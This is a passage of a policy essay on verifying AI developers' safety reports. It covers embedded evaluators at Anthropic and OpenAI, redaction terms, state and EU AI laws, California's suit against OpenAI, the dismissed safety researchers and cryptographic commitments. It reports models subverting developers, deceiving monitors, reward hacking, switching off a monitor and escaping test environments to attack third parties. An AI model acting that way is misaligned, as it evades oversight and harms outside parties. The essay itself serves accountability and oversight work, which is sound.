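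Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but sit inside the company and use its internal systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that every leading AI company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the company's training methods as well as its finished products. Amodei compared the team to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. He immediately committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it.

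Apollo Research's plan for its work at OpenAI gives a more detailed version of the argument. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer, a behaviour it calls subversion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
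- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

An outsider with access to a model could try to provoke subversion, but would need the company's training data to see what training rewarded and its internal records to see what the models did inside the company.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR had already begun a study at Anthropic when Amodei made his pledge. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews.

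METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered the estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and METR explained that its own figure was higher because it had included unreleased models, a calculation outsiders could not have made. The gap is small compared with METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8), so it isn't evidence that Anthropic misled anyone.

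Inside access also exposes evaluators to poor evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR's access matters more for a danger report when people dispute what the evidence means. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the conclusion about automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found it inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

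Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August edition of its risk report, along with extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of a model report rarely see this kind of disagreement from a well-informed outsider.

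Internal documents can also show whether the company's staff disagreed. METR says that when it reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report in 2025, the company shared an unredacted draft of a critique by its Alignment Stress-Testing Team. McCaslin and colleagues had asked developers to state such disagreements in their reports, but an evaluator who reads the internal critique doesn't have to rely on the developer's summary.

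### Anthropic's three levels of access

Anthropic announced its embedded team on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

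Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- On the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- On the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.
- On the top tier, where METR is, they have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

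SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is on the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of the previous edition of Anthropic's risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August edition. Anthropic has said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards.

SecureBio therefore has the weakest right to publish, although it studies one of the dangers that most worry governments. If Anthropic can block an unfavourable review, a favourable one is weaker evidence, because readers would see only favourable ones. Anthropic named SecureBio and its task in advance, so readers would notice a long silence, but they would not know whether Anthropic had withheld approval or SecureBio was still working.

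### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI had tried a smaller arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI escorted both researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so.

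On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that several AI companies had signed in September.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gives an unusually full account of its conditions in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will see the raw reasoning of a handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more as they go, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each request. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives,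 and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The terms of METR's new work at OpenAI are less settled. METR intends to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It will be able to sample saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It has also agreed in principle to test the monitors again. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI watch and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work.

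The table compares the agreements with the clearest terms. A dash marks a term that remains unconfirmed.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Staff and duration | Payment | Publication and redaction | Who gets the full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, research study | Internal data, including scores of unreleased models; about 15 interviews | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | None, but free use of models | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this | — |
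| METR at Anthropic, embedded team | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, with three exclusions | Six people, ongoing | None, under METR's policy | No veto over findings; narrow redactions that METR may question publicly | — |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report | — | — | Anthropic must approve publication | — |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | One person each for three weeks | None to METR, under its policy | Broad summary only; no right to disclose redactions | OpenAI |
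| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Six people for four months | — | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | — |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and documents | Approved staff for six weeks | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Safety and Security Committee |

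METR says its general policy is not to accept payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

### Which agreements cover dangerous capabilities

Most of this work doesn't check dangerous-capability results. SecureBio's review does, because it deals with chemical and biological weapons. METR's study and its review of the August risk report also do, because they deal with the ability to automate AI research, a capability for which Anthropic sets a threshold. The six-person METR team has a wider brief that includes risks, incidents and company practices.

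At OpenAI, all four organisations will examine alignment (whether models act as their developers intend), safeguards or monitoring, which OpenAI described as the focus of its first phase. None of the four has announced that it will check the biology or cyber scores in OpenAI's system cards. So when OpenAI rates a model High in biology, readers still depend on the company and outside testers.

The alignment work could still affect how much readers trust those scores. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests pick up deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating at a task). If the tests often miss deception, OpenAI has less reason to assume a model did its best on a biology test it failed. Favourable findings from Transluce would help rule out deliberate underperformance by the model, but not other problems with the biology tests, such as easy questions,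 missing tools or too few attempts.

### Turning a hidden gap into a visible one

A developer that gives evaluators inside access will usually insist on removing some material from the evaluators' published report. This harms readers less if the evaluators can tell them that material was removed.

In a hypothetical group of 100 reports by embedded evaluators, developers remove nothing from 70, harmless trade secrets from 20, and evidence of danger from ten. If the evaluators aren't allowed to disclose redactions, all 100 reports look complete, and readers can only assume that each has a 10% chance of hiding a danger. If the evaluators can disclose them, readers know that 70 reports are complete and that each of the other 30 has a one-in-three chance of hiding a danger. Developers with harmless secrets then have a reason to redact less, because each redaction makes them look worse.

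Readers would still be suspicious of the 20 harmless cases. An evaluator can reduce that suspicion by also stating whether the missing material affected its conclusions, as METR now does at the top of its reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, says they redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR described every redaction that mattered.

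METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the much less comforting statement that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

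If METR had not had the right to say that evidence had been redacted, it could have published the same estimate just as confidently, and readers would have mistaken the remaining evidence for the whole case. Instead, readers know that they are relying mainly on METR's judgement. Infobae reports that METR acknowledged the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The missing evidence also had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it.

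The summer pilot at OpenAI lacked this protection. METR and Redwood could not reveal on their own whether OpenAI had used its right to redact, so readers of the public summary can't tell how much, if anything, OpenAI removed. Both organisations disclosed this restriction and expected more transparency in future.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an AI agent once tried to switch off a monitor, but Apollo finds no record of it. Apollo can ask OpenAI for a signed statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, and a company has more to lose from a false formal statement than from a vague denial.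 But the rule also lets OpenAI keep a true account from the public when no records support it, since readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

### Results that Transluce cannot publish

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses internally but has not released. Its agreement forbids it to publish results about such models, so the public report can include only results from tests on released ones.

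Readers know about the gap because Transluce announced the ban before starting, but they can't learn anything about the results from it. If OpenAI redacted a particular result after seeing it, readers would have some reason to suspect bad news. Under a blanket ban, Transluce says nothing about an internal model, whether the model deceives testers once in 100 attempts or 40 times. Although OpenAI can't use the ban to remove only the bad results, the ban still removes them along with the good ones.

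The right to describe refusals helps only a little. Transluce may state that OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It might then warn readers that its opinion of OpenAI's tests rests partly on evidence it can't publish, but they would not know how serious that evidence was or whether it counted for or against the tests.

The ban also covers unreleased models, where inside access should help most because outsiders can already study released ones. If an agreement on biology or cyber tests contained the same ban, an evaluator could find that an internal model had crossed a capability threshold and be unable to tell the public until OpenAI released the model, and perhaps not even then.

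Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee. If the committee acts on a warning, the work can prevent harm even if the public isn't informed. In the summer pilot, OpenAI itself received the full report. Neither arrangement makes OpenAI's public claims much more credible, because readers can't see what the committee or the company learned or how it responded.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

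Many critics thought OpenAI's November agreements fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She considers interviews important because employees point out what outsiders have overlooked (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon.

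OpenAI also controls whom the assessors meet. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report that managers ignored a bad test result may not come forward on those terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR proposed in October. METR wanted evaluators to have roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

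OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Transluce expects a more complete assessment, with broader access, in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but agreed that the company had not met Altman's commitment.

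A narrow assessment can be credible if the claim based on it is equally narrow. METR could report what it found in one training run, and readers could rely on that. But OpenAI, or a careless reader, might mistake four limited assessments for a general endorsement of the company.

### How much six people can check

Anthropic's terms are broader, but its embedded team is small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Evaluators with employee-level access also get as many documents as employees do, and a team that tries to keep up with them all will have little time to run its own tests.

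After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

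But evaluators can deter concealment without reading everything. Suppose six evaluators can each check five test records a week and the company produces 300. They would have a 10% chance of finding any one false record, which is below the 20% needed to deter lying in the earlier example of a false all-clear. If the company had to falsify three records to support its story, the evaluators would find at least one about 27% of the time, which is enough. The evaluators must choose the records themselves, because they would have no chance of finding a false one if the company steered them towards 30 accurate ones.

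A small team can also answer a narrow question well. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress took the equivalent of two and a half people 11 weeks. A similar team could probably find out whether a company had left out a biology test or reported the wrong checkpoint, but it might miss problems it had no reason to look for.

Gyges objects that Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has over it. A bank can't dismiss its government examiners, but Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Doing so would do some damage to its reputation, because outsiders would notice that a team it had publicly invited was gone and would suspect a bad finding. Anthropic could more easily refuse individual documents or interviews, which outsiders wouldn't notice unless METR disclosed each refusal.

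### The companies' reasons for limits

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious users and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the information to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Companies also fear that an evaluator's staff could take secrets to a rival. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open in negotiations.

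Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's November report on similar grounds. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and worsen the risks that worried METR.

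His argument is plausible, but the company would have made the same redactions for purely commercial reasons. A fact can also be both a trade secret and the best evidence of risk. For example, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. To check that figure, a reader would need to know what else had changed at Anthropic, which is the kind of thing a rival would want to know.

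Dangerous-capability reports should cause fewer such conflicts. A developer can usually state how many biology tests it ran, which model it tested and whether the score passed a threshold without revealing how it trained the model. Test questions and elicitation methods may need to stay secret, but an embedded evaluator could still confirm that the published list of tests was complete. A developer could not easily cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse that check.

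## The case for legal duties and protected insiders

An evaluator can work inside a company only as long as the company allows it. Supporters of legal duties want to take that choice away from developers. They argue that readers can believe a danger report if the law makes testing compulsory, punishes false statements and protects employees who contradict their employer. Each measure depends on the others. A ban on false statements does nothing about a developer that never tested, and a regulator may never learn of a lie unless someone who saw the real score reports it.

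### What the laws require

California was the first US state to regulate these reports. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, it must publish a summary of the assessments it made under that framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can include this summary in a system card.

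New York legislators replaced a harsher version of the RAISE Act with *A. 9449*, which copies much of California's SB 53 but gives developers less time to report incidents.

The EU's AI Act covers more models and makes testing a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send a detailed model report to the EU's AI Office when they release a model. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or they can't find anyone qualified.

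| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Testing | Whatever the developer's own framework promises | The same | State-of-the-art evaluation, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour |
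| Reports | Public summary at release; summaries on internal use to the Office of Emergency Services | Public summary at release; summaries on internal use to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Model report to the AI Office, under the Code |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Outside evaluation | Not required | Not required | Required under the Code, with exceptions |
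| False statements | Banned, unless made in good faith and reasonable | The same | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

Neither American law sets a minimum standard for the tests. A developer's framework must describe how the company approaches "using third parties", and a company could truthfully write that it uses none. Earlier California proposals would have required third-party audits, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but the final law is narrower.

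The two states also define catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must be able to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. This definition appears to exclude cyberattacks that a person closely directs, so a developer that understated how much its model helps human hackers might not have made a false statement about catastrophic risk as the states define it.

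State laws may not last, either. SB 53 would no longer apply if Congress overrode state AI legislation, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A developer that expects the next attempt to succeed has less reason to fear a penalty that might be years away.

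The federal government has so far preferred promises to legal duties. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, but it is voluntary. A company that breaks it risks only embarrassment, unless it falsely claims to have complied, which could count as deception under ordinary consumer law.

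### What counts as a false statement

Good faith protects a developer accused of making a false statement in California or New York only if the statement was also reasonable under the circumstances. If a company sincerely reported that its model can't help build a weapon, after a test in which the model had one attempt and a broken tool, a court would have to decide whether anyone could reasonably rely on that test. A published standard such as STREAM might help the court decide. The ban on false statements could therefore reach developers that test badly as well as those that lie.

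New York's original version banned false or materially misleading statements and omissions only if the developer made them "knowingly", according to the National Law Review. Under the new version, the state doesn't have to prove knowledge, but the ban no longer mentions omissions.

Other parts of the two laws deal with omissions. A large developer must summarise the assessments it conducted under its framework, so if it ran ten and summarised seven, it could be fined for the incomplete report alone. Silent managers in Dye's model can pass for managers with no news, but a large developer that releases a model and publishes no results has visibly broken the law. It may still be able to leave out tests it ran outside the framework.

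Under SB 53, developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the original for five years. METR had to negotiate with Anthropic for the right to tell readers about redactions, whereas SB 53 requires developers to give readers similar information about their own reports. Because developers must keep the original, they can't redact a bad result and then claim it never existed unless they destroy evidence.

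### Whether the penalties are large enough

Both states cut their maximum fines before the laws took effect. Late changes to SB 53 lowered its maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's earlier text also allowed fines of up to $10 million, according to Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026). Even the smallest company that counts as a large developer has revenue of about $1.4 million a day, which is more than California's maximum fine.

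Suppose that such a company, with $500 million in revenue, gains $10 million by falsely reporting that its model is safe and releasing it early. The table applies the earlier rule for deterring a false report to show how likely detection must be to make lying unprofitable. It treats one euro as worth one dollar.

| Fine if caught | Chance of detection needed if the company also loses the $10 million | Chance needed if it keeps the $10 million |
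|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California; New York, first violation) | 91% | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million (New York, later violations) | 77% | No chance is high enough |
| $10 million (the maximum both states dropped) | 50% | 100% |
| $15 million (EU) | 40% | 67% |

No regulator is likely to catch 91% of false reports. The problem is worse for larger companies, because the American maximum fines are fixed while the EU maximum rises with turnover. If revenue and the gain from lying were both 40 times larger, the EU figures would stay the same, but California would have to catch more than 99% of false reports.

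A court could count several violations in one report, which would raise the total fine. A developer caught lying would also lose customers and staff. Those losses may deter lying better than the fines do, but they depend on someone discovering the lie.

The fines work much better against visible breaches. Anyone can see when a large developer releases a model without a report, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, and a summary costs far less than $1 million to write. The American laws should therefore be fairly good at making developers publish reports but much weaker at making those reports true.

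### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The case is the first major test of whether a court will hold an AI company to its public statements about safety. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes.

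The state makes two claims, both under laws that apply to any business. The first is that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems, violating the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a whole community or many people.

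The alleged deception concerns how OpenAI ran its tests. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta says the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint contrasts OpenAI's promises with models that cheat on tasks, deceive monitors and attack third parties.

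Bonta's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, the complaint says the office received "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding the full list of incidents the company knows about.

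OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says that since the break-in it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. It also says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will keep sharing information.

During the state's inquiry, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found on their own, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure is OpenAI's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. But it supports the case for legal duties, because a government with the power to demand answers obtained a number that voluntary reporting had not produced.

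The suit doesn't accuse OpenAI of falsifying a dangerous-capability score, but the same law could apply to a developer that did, including one too small for SB 53 to cover or one that misled customers about help for human hackers. The outcome may depend largely on how specific the disputed assurances were. American courts often treat vague praise of a product as opinion that no sensible customer would rely on. "We test under strict controls" is closer to such praise than "a person watched every test run", which a log could disprove. If the court finds OpenAI's assurances too vague to be deceptive, other developers will learn that they can avoid liability by keeping their own assurances vague.

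California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted only 80 incidents and the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the total would be $400,000, although it might count violations differently. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. Giving up profits would remove the gain from a lie but would not deter much by itself, since a company caught lying would end up no worse off than an honest one. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost the company far more than the fines.

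### How insiders make lying risky

A developer that publishes a false score risks being reported by anyone who saw the true one. Suppose 30 employees know the true score, and each has a 1% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 26%, above the 20% needed to deter lying in the earlier example of a false all-clear. If fear of dismissal halves each employee's chance of speaking, the total falls to 14%, which is too low to deter lying. The company could also share the true score with only ten people, which would reduce the total to about 10% even if each still had a 1% chance of reporting it, but fewer staff could then use the result to make the model safer.

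Insiders also make accusations more accurate. An outsider may only suspect that a score is too low, whereas an employee can tell investigators which record to ask for.

California already protected employees who reported what they had reasonable cause to believe was a violation of the law. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a false model report such a violation. It also protects employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Developers may not retaliate against them or use contracts to silence them, and an employee who sues successfully can recover legal fees. Large developers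 must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

New York's original law prohibited retaliation against employees who told the developer or the attorney general about serious risks. The amended version has no section on employee protection, so employees in New York would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

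An employee who talks to an outside evaluator has weaker legal protection. SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures does not include METR or Redwood Research, even when the developer has invited them in. Legislators could fix this by adding approved evaluators to the list.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, who worked on that inquiry for METR. Security staff examined their phones and saw that some of the researchers had used disappearing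 messages to talk to Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal.

OpenAI says the researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company described a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It gave no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

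All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and gave him nothing in writing. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

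Wang's case had less to do with outside evaluators. She says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to Wang, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

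Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't fairly publish, and a company is entitled to protect its designs. But the dismissals can discourage other employees whatever the reason for them. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

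In a letter to OpenAI's board, the three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz notes that the company would say this whether or not it was sincere, and he sees clear rules as an early test of its sincerity. Clear rules would also help OpenAI, because it could then point to the specific rule an employee had broken.

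### The objection that liability discourages testing

Punishing developers for what they know may lead them to find out less. California's complaint shows why a company's lawyers might worry, because OpenAI would have given the state less to quote if it had done less research and published fewer warnings. The state alleges that OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta noted that the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he cited a research report in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

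In a simple example, a developer's model has a 10% chance of causing harm for which the developer would pay 100 in damages, so it expects to lose 10. If it tests the model, finds the danger and adds safeguards, it can cut the chance of harm to 5%. But the test would also leave a written record that the developer knew of the danger, and a court might then triple the damages. If it did, the developer's expected loss would be 5% of 300, or 15, so testing would leave it worse off even though the public would be safer.

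A duty to test can reverse this. If courts treat a developer that failed to test as harshly as one that knew of the danger, a developer that doesn't test expects to lose 10% of 300, or 30, and does better by testing. A fine of more than 5 for not testing would have the same effect. The good-faith defence also helps, because a developer that tests properly but makes a reasonable mistake won't pay a penalty for its false statement.

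The duty works only if it specifies how thoroughly the developer must test for dangerous capabilities. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise very little. A company that replaced "will pause" with "may consider pausing" would reduce its legal risk and tell readers less about what it would do. It would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days, but SB 53 does not require the justification to be good.

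Legislators can discourage vague reports by listing what a report must contain. SB 53 already requires a summary of results, but a sentence such as Meta's all-clear for Llama 3.1 might qualify. A law could instead require the kind of detail listed in STREAM. The EU's Code comes closest, with provisions for state-of-the-art elicitation and for precautions against models that underperform on purpose. The AI Office can also question what signatories submit. But the public may see only a summary of the model report, and so has to trust the AI Office to notice a weak test.

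## The case for technical proof and confidential checking

A regulator may have good reason to keep a full report from the public, because test questions and elicitation methods can help attackers or competitors. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models. The developer may not want to give the evaluator its model's weights, which could leak, and the evaluator may not want to show the developer its questions, which the developer could train on.

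Supporters of technical proof argue that outsiders can check a test result without seeing any of this material. They draw on three tools from computer security: cryptographic commitments, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs. Others prefer to show the material to a few trusted people, who then tell the public what they concluded.

### Fingerprints of models and tests

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer fix the contents of a file in advance without revealing them. The developer runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one number in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string. If the developer publishes the string before a test and later gives the file to a court, the court can run the file through the same function and check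 whether the strings match.

Evaluators can commit to their questions in the same way and later prove that they did not swap hard questions for easy ones. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) suggest that a company or regulator could keep a benchmark off the internet so that developers can't train on it. They warn that a score on a wholly secret benchmark is meaningless by itself, although readers can compare scores to see which model did better.

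People can sometimes guess a short file's contents from its fingerprint. If a developer committed to a file containing only a whole-number score from 0 to 100, anyone could compute all 101 possible fingerprints and find the match. To prevent this, the developer has to add a long random number to the file before computing the fingerprint, then reveal that number together with the score.

A developer could also cheat by making several commitments. It might publish fingerprints of ten different danger thresholds and later reveal only one that its model stayed below. A public log whose entries nobody can delete lets readers catch this by counting the fingerprints. With such a log, a commitment takes an honest developer almost no effort and exposes a developer that changes its claims, but it doesn't show that anyone ran the test.

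### Hardware that signs a score

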